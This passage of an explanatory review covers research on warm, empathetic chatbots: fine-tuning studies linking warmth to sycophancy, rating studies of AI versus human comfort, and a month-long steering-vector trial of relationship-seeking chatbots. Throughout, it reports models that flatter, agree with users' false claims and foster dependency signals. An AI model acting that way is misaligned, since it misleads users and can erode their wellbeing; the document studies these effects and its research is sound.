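On average, the models lost 6.3 points after training on unchanged replies and 5.9 after training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests. If they are right, training on such conversations could make a model less accurate whatever the tone of the replies.

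This is a serious objection to blaming warmth alone, but it does not overturn the Oxford result. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, and only models of about 8 billion parameters, the size at which Ibrahim and colleagues also saw a loss of general knowledge. The larger Oxford models lost little or no accuracy after cold training on the same kind of conversation. In the later study, two of the three tests in the table were multiple-choice, which gives a model little opportunity to go along with a user's mistakes. On TriviaQA, where the models wrote their own answers, training on warm replies lowered Llama's and Qwen's scores by four points more than training on unchanged replies did, although DeepSeek showed the opposite.

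Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples from sources that resembled the tests. After warm training on this set, all three models scored within three points of their original results on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, perhaps partly because of that resemblance. The models also gained less warmth. On a test of counselling replies, Llama's score rose by 0.14, compared with 0.81 after warm training on ShareGPT.

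The warm models still did worse on a test of whether pressure makes a model contradict the beliefs it otherwise states. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27% and DeepSeek's from 68% to 55%. When Shi and colleagues varied the tone by subject, using a firm tone where users pressed for agreement and a warm one for emotional support, the scores fell only to 42% and 62%. The test has just 125 questions and its results varied widely elsewhere in the study, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But they suggest that using a warm tone on every subject is riskier than using it only where users need comfort.

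In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for empathy, much as RLVER had done with the same small model. In their single training run, the model's empathy improved, but its factual recall and honesty got worse.

### Warm replies that hold their ground

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. In most ordinary conversations, a warm reply is also an agreeable one, so a model trained on those conversations has little opportunity to learn to separate the two. They do not claim that every way of teaching warmth reduces accuracy by the same amount.

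In June, Cheung and Yang (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, but measured safety instead of factual accuracy. They rewrote ShareGPT conversations in two ways. One copied the Oxford method and made only the chatbot's replies warmer. The other also made the users blunt and sceptical, and had the chatbot respond calmly and warmly. In the driving example, a user might snap that the chatbot knows nothing about roundabouts, and the chatbot would stay friendly without giving in.

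The Oxford-style data weakened safety in some of the four small models, whereas the warm models in the *Nature* paper refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Both results can be right, because the models, tests and training settings differed, and Cheung and Yang changed the parameters much faster. Training on the conversations with difficult users made all four models safer and warmer-sounding than the originals, though two of them gained only about half as much warmth as with the Oxford method. Cheung and Yang conclude that the side effects come from how developers build the training data, not from empathy itself. Their results support this for safety, but the same data may not protect factual accuracy.

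Studies of models' activations suggest why warmth and sycophancy are hard to separate. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that the internal patterns for the two traits overlap. Pushing a model away from sycophancy also made it less warm, even after the researchers had removed the shared part of the patterns. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) is more encouraging because its experiments changed agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims and flattering praise separately. Developers may therefore be able to reduce agreement with false claims without making a model disagree with users who are right.

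People may also confuse sycophancy with empathy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports a consistent link between how sycophantic and how empathetic people perceive a chatbot to be. A company that relies on users' ratings to check for warmth could end up rewarding flattery, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

### Do newer models face the same trade-off?

All five Oxford models date from 2024. The follow-up studies fine-tuned only models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so none repeated the experiment on the leading models of 2026. Shah and Mishra (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, had 13 small open models play 275 characters and found that more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in nine of the models. This extends the pattern to more models, but being agreeable partly means going along with others, so some of the link is there by definition.

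Evidence about larger models comes mostly from the companies that make them. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after the complaints of August 2025, and BGR's *AI Personality Changes* quotes the company as saying that "internal tests show no rise in sycophancy". This is compatible with the Oxford result because OpenAI only added small touches such as "Good question", which were far milder than the Oxford rewriting.

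Anthropic reports signs of a trade-off in its Claude 4.5 models. It had them continue real conversations begun by older Claude models, including some that had turned sycophantic, and measured how often the new models corrected course. Haiku 4.5 did so in 37% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which could feel excessive to users, and had reduced this tendency in Opus. Yet in simulated conversations that the models handled from the start, all three scored 70 to 85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. The trade-off may therefore be strongest when a model has to correct a conversation already under way.

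For a later model, Opus 4.7, Anthropic added training data on relationship advice. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on that subject, and that the improvement extended to other subjects. Developers can therefore reduce sycophancy by choosing different training examples. But a model could also become less sycophantic by becoming colder, so finding out whether developers can reduce sycophancy without reducing warmth requires measuring both in the same model.

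## Comparing comfort written by AI with comfort written by people

People who read messages of comfort without knowing who wrote them usually find the AI's messages more empathetic. Much of the evidence comes from health care. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots' replies to real patients with replies from doctors, nurses and other staff. The chatbots scored significantly higher for empathy in 13 studies, and dermatologists scored higher in the other two.

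The studies used different rating scales. To pool 13 of them, Howcroft and colleagues converted each result into a standardised mean difference:

standardised mean difference = (average AI rating − average human rating) / standard deviation of the ratings

The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread around their average, so dividing by it makes results from five-point and ten-point scales comparable. The pooled difference was 0.87 standard deviations in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would outscore a randomly chosen human reply about 73% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

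The average combines very different results. Howcroft and colleagues attribute 97% of the variation between the studies to real differences rather than chance, and the four GPT-3.5 studies gave a difference of only 0.51. The human replies were sometimes weak. In a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, raters judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies empathetic but only 4.6% of those by physicians, who were unpaid and answering strangers on Reddit. In another study, ChatGPT's full-length replies scored higher than those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief replies did not score significantly higher. Some of AI's advantage in medicine may therefore come from busy people writing short answers.

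*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference of 1.02, but it pooled only four studies, found no randomised trials, and reviewed some of the same research, including the Reddit study. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond medicine. Gueorguieva and colleagues give its pooled estimate as 0.54, based on 19 effects that all favoured AI. On the same bell-curve assumption, the AI reply would score higher about 65% of the time.

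### Crisis responders and onlookers

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) wrote ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences and compared GPT-4's replies with those of people who were trying to be kind. In two experiments the human replies came from the best five of ten online writers, and in the other two from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis helpline. Across the four experiments, 556 people read AI and human replies side by side and rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5.

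In the larger experiment with crisis responders, GPT-4's replies scored an average of 4.08, compared with 3.47 for the responders' replies. Raters who did not know who had written each reply preferred the AI's 74% of the time. GPT-4's lead was larger for replies about bad experiences (0.71 points) than for replies about good ones (0.51).

This is weaker evidence against crisis responders than it seems. The study included only five, who normally help people by telephone, where they can hear the caller's voice and ask questions. Here, each wrote one reply to each of the ten accounts, without any further conversation. Raters found their replies no more compassionate than those of the selected amateurs, which suggests that the task made little use of their training.

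The raters were also onlookers judging replies to other people's questions, as in all the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed. An onlooker can judge whether a message sounds considerate, but is less likely to notice that it misses what the person needed. Of the 15 health care studies, 14 measured empathy with unvalidated methods, often a single question. Developers also train chatbots on people's preferences between replies, so studies that ask people to rate replies test the models on something close to what they were trained to do.

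### What users think after a whole conversation

In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 employees of a large technology company held 695 conversations with AI assistants over about four weeks, discussing their own work tasks and personal problems. The conversations averaged ten turns, and the assistants were built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, all now old. Afterwards, the employees themselves rated each of the assistant's replies on seven aspects of empathy, such as whether it understood their point of view and remembered what they had said.

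Users gave an average rating of good or very good to 90% of the 672 conversations that the researchers could anonymise. A version of GPT-4 instructed to be empathetic scored 0.35 to 0.47 points higher than the other assistants on a five-point scale. Reply length made no significant difference, so long replies alone do not explain why people find AI empathetic.

Conversations with a single poor reply were rated much lower overall, by 0.66 points after adjusting for the user, the model and the topic. The same person rated both the reply and the conversation, so a user who disliked the assistant from the start may have marked everything down. But users' comments suggest that some replies did damage the conversation. One user, worried about several projects, found a list of seven suggestions overwhelming, and the assistant apologised but then offered three more. Another, heartbroken over suing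 a sister, got a stock reply saying the assistant was unable to help. By contrast, a user whose dog seemed sick felt heard when the assistant recalled that their walks had become shorter.

Suh and colleagues had no human partners for comparison, so their results can't show whether people would have done better. *HEART* compared people with models in longer conversations, but each person or model wrote only the next reply, and onlookers again rated the replies.

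The more recent *Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026) brought raters closer to the recipient's position by asking 431 people to imagine receiving online abuse and then rate supportive replies. On a seven-point scale for emotional validation, GPT-4o's replies averaged 5.25, laypeople's 4.38 and mental health professionals' 4.07. GPT-4o's replies also made participants feel more heard and more able to cope.

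In a larger set of replies, four language models suggested an average of 5.6 ways of coping, while people suggested 1.3. Laypeople mostly advised ignoring or blocking the harasser, while the models tended to suggest active steps such as reporting or confronting them. Participants found such advice empowering, but they did not have to act on it, and confronting a real harasser could make things worse.

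### A sequence that most AI replies follow

Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that models have learned a formula that people like. In their first study, replies by people with a background in psychology received an average empathy rating of 3.71, compared with 4.14 to 4.20 for the three models. Greater length can't explain the higher ratings for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, because their replies averaged 147 and 166 words, while those written by people averaged 234.

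Annotators marked each phrase that used one of the ten tactics, which turned every reply into a string of letters. Seven tactics make up the formula:

- X, emotional expression, such as "I'm so sorry"
- P, paraphrasing what the person wrote
- V, validating their feelings
- E, empowerment, or praise for their character and abilities
- A, advice
- I, information
- R, reappraisal, which helps them see the situation differently

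The other three tactics are disclosing something about oneself, offering assistance and asking questions. The researchers write the formula as a regular expression, a notation that programmers use to describe patterns in text:

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+

A question mark means a part is optional, a plus sign means the part occurs at least once, and square brackets allow any of the letters inside them, in any order. An invented reply to the learner driver who wrote "I failed my driving test again, I'm useless" shows how this works.

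| Reply | Tactic | Part of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry to hear that." | X | X? |
| "You've failed again, and it's left you feeling useless." | P | [PV]+ |
| "Anyone would be upset." | V | [PV]+ |
| "You can do this." | E | [XE]? |
| "Go through the examiner's report with your instructor." | A | [AIP]+ |
| "It lists every fault." | I | [AIP]+ |
| "One bad drive doesn't make you useless." | R | [VXER]+ |
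| "Practise your weak points first." | A | [AIP]+ |
| "It's fine to feel low tonight." | V | [VXER]+ |
| "Book a new date when you're ready." | A | [AIP]+ |

The reply becomes XPVEAIRAVA, and the entire string fits the formula. A friend might instead write, "I failed three times and cried in the car park after the last one. What did they get you for?" This is a disclosure followed by a question, so it does not fit the formula at all.

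The formula, or a complete shorter version of it, matched 83 to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the human ones. In the model replies it matched, it covered 85 to 92% of the tactics. The researchers had found the pattern in these same replies, so they tested it again on replies to 1,000 other Reddit posts, which a language model annotated. It matched 60 to 83% of replies from three newer models but only 6.4% of well-rated comments by Reddit users. How varied human replies are therefore depends on who writes them. People with a background in psychology followed the formula far more often than Reddit users did, perhaps because some had learned similar techniques.

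None of this proves that the formula causes the high ratings, because Gueorguieva and colleagues did not compare otherwise similar replies with and without it. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) provides some support, using 65 questions from the Reddit study of physicians. Coders who did not know who had written each reply rated ChatGPT's replies as more validating than the physicians' (1.81 against 1.19 on a three-point scale) and much less hurried (1.11 against 2.42). Other readers also tended to give higher empathy ratings to replies with more of the supportive features.

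Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, offers a possible reason for both the quality and the sameness. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, he compares a model's reply to the average of many people's guesses at a cow's weight, which can be closer than almost any single guess. A model learns from a vast number of supportive messages, and averaging them removes the clumsiness of individual writers. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a cow's weight, comfort has no single correct answer. Averaging also removes the odd personal remark that may mean most to a particular reader.

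Readers may tire of the formula. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to start noticing it after several conversations, an effect that studies of single replies would miss. They also point out that a model that comforts everyone in the same way ignores part of each person's situation. For example, it may validate someone who needs to hear that they are wrong.

### How much the label matters

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested whether changing only the supposed author of a reply affects how people respond to it. In nine studies, 6,282 participants received replies about their own emotional situations. AI wrote the replies, but the researchers attributed some to a person. Participants rated the replies attributed to a person as more empathetic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative feelings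 after reading them. The difference held for short and long replies, different delays and several language models. It came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care.

Participants who came to believe that their human correspondent had used AI also gave lower ratings, although the researchers had not suggested this idea to them.

AI wrote every reply in these studies, so they cannot show whether the label matters more than the words. Ruben and colleagues varied both. Each of their 1,454 participants imagined being the patient and read one reply, written by ChatGPT or a physician and labelled correctly or incorrectly. The table gives the average empathy ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

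| Actual author | Labelled as physician | Labelled as chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Having ChatGPT write the response raised the rating by about 1 point, and labelling the response as a physician's raised it by about 0.3. When the labels were truthful, the chatbot still scored higher than the physician, at 3.30 compared with 2.58. However, the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or could not identify the stated author. This left 978 participants with a physician label but only 476 with a chatbot label. If the groups began at a similar size, the exclusions removed many more people from the chatbot-label group, and the remaining participants in the two groups may have differed in more than the label they saw.

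Ovsyannikova and colleagues found a larger effect of labelling. Truthful labels cut GPT-4's lead over the crisis responders from 0.83 to 0.38 points, and raters' preference for its replies from 74% to 62%.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, challenge the idea that people generally rate AI lower. In their first experiment, 641 people rated advice about a troubled relationship, written by either people or GPT-4. The advice was labelled as human, labelled as AI or left unlabelled. GPT-4's advice scored higher for quality, understanding and the apparent wish to help, whatever the label. The label had no statistically significant effect.

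That result is less contradictory than it first appears. The researchers excluded 31% of the original participants for failing to recall their instructions, so the label may have been easy to overlook. They also used a strict threshold for significance. The average was lower under the AI label than under the human label in all eight comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.22 points.

In the second experiment, every page showed the label with a picture of a person or a robot. The AI label now lowered the quality rating from 3.91 to 3.60 and the emotional empathy rating from 3.41 to 3.08. The lower empathy rating is not necessarily prejudice. The question was whether the author seemed to experience similar emotions or situations, and a reader who knows that the author is a language model has good reason to answer no.

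The studies also put readers in different positions. Rubin and colleagues' participants had written about their own lives and may have wanted someone to care, while Festor and colleagues' participants were judging advice to someone else. That advice also came from the 50 human and 50 AI texts that earlier readers thought most likely to be human, which may have made the AI label less believable or less off-putting. Both sets of results would make sense if the penalty for the AI label were small for onlookers and larger for people who want care, but no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of reader.

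An experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) gives this explanation some support. Participants described their own difficulties and received replies from other people or from Microsoft's Bing Chat. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues' summary, the AI's replies generally did better, but participants felt equally heard by both when the replies were truthfully labelled. Among onlookers, truthful labels only reduced the AI's advantage. In Neuroscience News' *AI vs. Human Empathy*, Wakslak adds that the penalty for the AI label is smaller among people who feel more positive about AI. The penalty could therefore shrink as people get used to chatbots.

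### Why people still choose a person

Rubin and colleagues' participants consistently chose human contact when they wanted emotional engagement. Festor and colleagues note that these participants would even wait considerably longer for a person's reply rather than accept an immediate one from AI. Ong and colleagues describe this as a paradox, because people may prefer human empathy even when they rate AI's more highly. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) report the same difference between ratings and choices.

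The paradox weakens because people rate only the message, but also consider the sender when choosing whom to turn to. If the learner driver's friend texts "ugh, sorry, ring you at nine?", a panel of raters would probably prefer the ten-part reply in the table. But the learner might still choose the friend, who is giving up part of an evening and will still be around for the next test.

*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) argues that real empathy leads people to expect closeness and future commitment from whoever shows it, but that empathy predicts these less reliably when it takes little effort, is automated or is outsourced. This would explain why people think less of a message that a friend has polished with AI, even if the wording has improved. In the Association for Psychological Science's article, Desmond Ong similarly describes empathy between people as a way of building relationships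 that can provide help later.

A simpler explanation, which APS Observer's *Teaching* attributes to Ong and colleagues, is that people mistrust machines, especially new ones. That mistrust should fade with good experiences, whereas a chatbot's sympathy would remain a poor sign of future commitment however familiar people became with chatbots. Short experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

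People who prefer comfort from a person also may not have anyone available. Someone awake at two in the morning may be choosing between a chatbot and nobody, a choice most of these experiments did not offer. The Association for Psychological Science cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults and 13% of adolescents had used AI for emotional support or mental health advice.

### Can a system without feelings empathise?

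Perry (2023) and Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2022) argue that AI cannot truly empathise because it has no emotions. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Empathy in the full sense includes sharing another person's feelings.
2. Only something that has feelings can share them.
3. A language model has no feelings.
4. A language model therefore cannot empathise in the full sense, however good its replies are.

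Montemayor and colleagues call this an obstacle "in principle". A model that chose its words better would still lack what the second premise requires.

The first premise depends on how one defines empathy, which psychologists disagree about. Mark Davis, an emeritus professor at Eckerd College, and colleagues want researchers to use narrower terms, such as perspective taking, vicarious emotion and compassion. In those terms, the argument rules out vicarious emotion in a system without feelings, but showing that such a system cannot take someone's perspective would require a separate argument. The third premise is widely held, and the emotion patterns that Sofroniew and colleagues found inside Claude do not refute it.

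Ratings cannot settle the matter either, because readers' impressions of a text are not evidence of what its author felt. A novelist can write a convincing letter of sympathy from an invented character. Festor and colleagues see support for the "in principle" argument in their findings on emotional empathy, the one quality on which GPT-4's advice did not beat human advice, but readers' ratings of the two did not differ significantly.

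To conclude that AI should not take over the work of comforting people, one needs a further premise: that comfort has little value unless someone feels it. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, instead ask how a chatbot's expressions of empathy make people feel. They accept that the empathy is simulated, and their case can also be set out in steps:

1. Comfort matters largely because of what it does for the person who receives it.
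2. A message can make someone feel understood and supported even if its author feels nothing.
3. Human empathy is biased, for instance towards people close to us, and AI can simulate empathy without the same biases.
4. AI's expressions of empathy could therefore improve people's lives.

This conclusion is compatible with the first argument's, because a chatbot might be unable to empathise and still do some good. The disagreement is over whether that good depends on believing that someone cares, and the label experiments suggest that it partly does. Rubin and colleagues' participants felt better when they thought a person had replied. But the belief is not essential, since Ruben and colleagues' participants rated ChatGPT's openly labelled replies well above the physicians'.

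These results give health services an awkward incentive to have doctors sign messages written by AI. ChatGPT's words received the highest score in Ruben and colleagues' table, 3.65, when they appeared under a physician's name, and a clinic could get the same effect. The signature is at least partly honest if the doctor has read and corrected the message, but otherwise some of the patient's comfort rests on a false belief that a doctor took the time to write it.

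The claim that AI simulates empathy without human biases also needs qualification. A chatbot does not tire of hearing about a stranger's troubles, but the memory experiments described earlier found that models can change their advice according to a user's age, gender or health. Ovsyannikova and colleagues, including Inzlicht, add that people who rely heavily on empathetic AI may come to expect unconditional support from everyone else.

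The weakest step in the case for empathetic AI is inferring from the rating studies that highly rated messages benefit people. In the *Science* experiments on sycophancy, people also gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to apologise. A message can sound caring, and even lift someone's mood for an evening, without making them less lonely a month later. Only trials lasting several weeks can test for that longer-term benefit.

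## A four-week trial of chatbots made more or less friendly

One four-week trial varied how strongly a chatbot presented itself as a friend. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which studied 3,534 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI. They posted the study in December 2025 and have since revised it.

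The researchers varied the chatbots' relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour that presents a chatbot as a social partner. This includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user.

### Adding a direction to the model's activations

To vary this behaviour, the researchers added a list of numbers called a steering vector to the model's activations, as Anthropic's researchers did with emotion vectors in Claude. The calculation was

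h′ = h + λv

where h is the activations for a token at one layer of the model, v is the steering vector and λ (lambda) is its strength. At λ = 0 the model is unchanged. At λ = +1 the software adds one full copy of the vector, which makes the model more relationship-seeking, and at λ = −1 it subtracts one, which makes the model more formal and distant. The team used five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1) and applied the vector at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta.

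Two invented replies to the learner driver who has failed again show the ends of the scale. A model at λ = +1 might say, "Oh no, I was really rooting for you! I still remember how nervous I got before my big days." A model at λ = −1 might say, "The examiner's report lists the faults. Review these before rebooking."

To find v, the researchers had three language models write thousands of test cases, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. They then adjusted v, and left the model's own parameters alone, to make the following quantity as large as possible (in simplified form):

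d × [ log( P(r⁺ | h + dv) / P(r⁺ | h) ) − log( P(r⁻ | h + dv) / P(r⁻ | h) ) ]

Here r⁺ is the relationship-seeking reply, r⁻ is the avoiding one, P is the probability the model gives to a reply, and d is +1 or −1 at random. If d is +1 and adding the vector doubles the probability of the relationship-seeking reply and halves that of the avoiding one, the quantity is log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39. If the vector doubled both probabilities, the quantity would be zero, so training favours only vectors that separate the two kinds of reply. When d is −1, subtracting the vector must have the opposite effect, which is why one vector can make the model either warmer or colder.

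A company would normally make a chatbot friendlier by writing "be friendly" in the system prompt. Kirk and colleagues used steering instead, for two reasons. First, they wanted fine control over how friendly the chatbot was. On a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, each unit of steering raised Llama's score by 2.39 points, while equivalent steps in the wording of a prompt raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 1.83 and GPT-4o's by 0.78. Second, they wanted a manner that participants could not switch off, because a participant who did so would in effect have moved to a different group. When simulated users asked a friendly model to act more like a tool, the scores of prompted models dropped by about four points, while those of steered models moved by less than 0.25. But the researchers ran this check at strengths of ±1.5, beyond any they used in the trial, so the milder versions may have been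 easier to override.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, finds that steering works on average but that its effects vary from one input to the next and are unreliable for many behaviours. Kirk and colleagues therefore tested their vector on 297 people before the trial. Perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, and the replies did not become significantly less coherent.

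The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its friendliness. On benchmark tests, the average sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5, while general knowledge stayed about the same within the range used in the trial. The rise in sycophancy agrees with the Oxford finding on warmth. Participants with a friendlier chatbot probably also had a more sycophantic one, so the trial cannot fully separate the effects of the two traits.

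### Twenty versions of the same month

The researchers chose 2,028 participants for the main trial to match the UK census. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a steering vector strength, a topic (emotional and personal matters, or UK policy debates), and a model with or without access to the participant's earlier chats. The five strengths, two topics and two memory settings made 20 groups of about 100 people each.

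A second study randomly assigned another 1,506 people to the same conditions, but they had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later. Its purpose was to show which effects need repeated use.

For most results, the researchers compared the average of the two friendly settings with the average of the two cold ones, leaving out the unaltered model. The differences below are therefore between a chatbot made friendlier than normal and one made colder than normal. A company that only made its usual chatbot friendlier should expect smaller differences.

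### An early lead that shrank

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. Averaged over the month, they found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging (by 7.4 points) and more likeable (by 5.4 points), but no more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points, well within chance). Appeal was highest at moderate strength, around λ = +0.5, and lower at full strength, where the chatbot's claims to have a personal life may have put people off.

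The friendly versions led the cold ones by 11 points on engagement in the first session, but by only 4 points in the twentieth. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people rating the cold chatbots higher over time.

A developer who asks people which reply they prefer after one conversation will measure an 11-point advantage for the friendly version, but after a month that advantage falls to 4 points. Kirk and colleagues argue that short-term preferences, which developers usually train on, overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour later. They are right, though developers who ran a month-long test would still have chosen the friendly version. If both trends had continued at the same pace, its lead would have vanished after about 11 more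 sessions, but nobody knows whether they would have.

The pattern was similar for emotional topics. At first, people who talked about their own lives liked the chatbot more than people who discussed policy did. Over the whole month, however, they found it no more engaging and rated it 4.3 points less helpful.

### Sadder to leave, less understood

Each week participants also reported how sad they felt when conversations ended, which was the researchers' main measure of attachment. Sadness was 6.0 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions than with the cold ones. People using the relationship-seeking versions also felt better understood (by 10.3 points), relied on the chatbot a little more (2.7) and were slightly more comfortable sharing personal information (2.5). Attachment, like appeal, was highest when the chatbot was moderately relationship-seeking.

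Over the month, participants' sadness at parting from the chatbot rose by 1.9 points a week on average across all versions, and somewhat faster with the friendlier ones. Their sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, again faster with the friendlier ones. In a good friendship, one would expect people to feel better understood as they get to know each other, even as the early excitement wears off.

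Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. They may have been reacting to the approaching end of the study rather than to a bond that had been growing steadily. The friendly versions also kept their advantage in understanding, which shrank by only an estimated two points or so.

At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Payment was fixed, so participants weren't paid for the extra time a goodbye took. About 44% chose to say goodbye. Their average score for sadness at parting was 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who left, which suggests that the weekly question had measured something real.

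However, goodbyes were no more common overall with the friendly versions than with the cold ones. The rate was highest at moderate friendliness, but it was also raised at the coldest setting. Kirk and colleagues suspect that people there were curious how such a formal system would respond. At that setting, 15.8% felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% at the other settings. A goodbye is therefore an ambiguous sign of attachment, since it may sometimes reflect only politeness or curiosity.

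### No measurable gain in health

Before and after the month, participants filled in established questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. The researchers combined the answers into a score for emotional health and another for social health.

Relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to emotional health (−0.02 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) or social health (0.05, −0.04 to 0.13). These intervals are narrow enough that the trial is unlikely to have missed a large average benefit or harm over four weeks. People felt 2.9 points more positive just after talking to a friendly version than after a cold one, but this difference also faded over the weeks.

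In the first version of the paper, participants who discussed their emotions for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.09 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the emotional group was no worse off and the policy group was better off. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a missed opportunity rather than direct harm. The effect is small and only just statistically significant, and the study used a general-purpose model not trained as a therapist. Still, the result does not support the idea that talking daily about one's feelings with such a chatbot improves them.

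### Wanting without liking

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but people can want something without liking it, as when someone keeps reaching for a phone that stopped being fun long ago. In severe cases, such as drug addiction, people keep pursuing something they no longer enjoy even as it ruins their health.

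Kirk and colleagues looked for this separation in each participant. They measured liking with daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting with weekly ratings of sadness at parting from it. They then estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month. The table gives the share of participants with each pattern, as reported in the first version of the paper.

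| Pattern | Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing engagement | Rose | Rose | 44.8% |
| Dependency pattern | Fell | Rose | 23.4% |
| Growing disengagement | Fell | Fell | 19.1% |
| Satisfied without wanting more | Rose | Fell | 12.7% |

Nearly a quarter of participants (23.4%) therefore showed what the researchers call signals of dependency formation. That is a strong term for what they counted, because only the direction of each trend mattered. Someone whose liking fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point was grouped with people whose changes were much larger. Sadness rose for most people, so a slight drop in liking was often enough to be counted. Some of these participants would probably have shown the same pattern with any chatbot, or with any daily task they were about to lose. The useful evidence is the difference between participants randomly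 assigned to different versions.

At the end of the month, people who had used the friendly versions were also more inclined to seek companionship or emotional support from AI in future, by 5.8 points after adjusting for their answers at the start. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. An intention is weaker evidence of wanting than behaviour, but it is closer to the ordinary meaning of wanting than sadness is.

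### From an odds ratio to one person in 23

The revised paper reports that relationship-seeking models raised the odds of the dependency pattern, with an odds ratio of 1.28. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who have it divided by the share who do not, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. Few readers can tell from this how many people are affected, so the researchers converted it into the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology:

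number needed to harm = 1 / (share in exposed group − share in comparison group)

The result is how many people must be exposed for one more of them to have the outcome. The conversion requires a starting share. Suppose that 21% of people with the cold versions show the pattern, which is consistent with the reported results:

1. Their odds are 0.21 / 0.79 = 0.266.
2. An odds ratio of 1.28 raises the odds to 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340.
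3. Odds of 0.340 correspond to a share of 0.340 / 1.340 = 25.4%.
4. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, and 1 / 0.044 is about 23.

Among every 23 people using a friendly chatbot, about six would show the pattern, compared with about five if they used a cold one. This difference depends heavily on how common the pattern is with a cold chatbot. If only 5% of people had shown it with a cold chatbot, the same odds ratio would mean one extra person in about 76.

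The estimated effect was slightly larger in the first version of the paper than in the revision, with an odds ratio of 1.32 and one extra person in 20. The first version also combined the two conditions most typical of companion apps, a friendly model and emotional topics, and estimated one extra person in 12 compared with a cold model that discussed politics.

A larger share of participants said goodbye after a month of conversations (43.9%) than after a single one (28.0%), with an odds ratio of 2.02. The first version of the paper describes the monthly group as "twice as likely" to say goodbye, which is an easy misreading of an odds ratio when the outcome is common. The odds doubled, but the share was 1.57 times as high.

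### Memory changed little

Of the participants whose chatbot could draw on earlier chats, 83.6% thought it was personalised, compared with 33.0% of the others. Access to earlier chats made no significant difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found the chatbot, or to their emotional and social health. The table compares the effects of this access with those of the other two conditions, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

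| Rating | Friendly rather than cold model | Emotional rather than political topics | Memory rather than none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 | no significant change |
| Helpful | no significant change | −4.3 | no significant change |
| More a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 | +3.0 |
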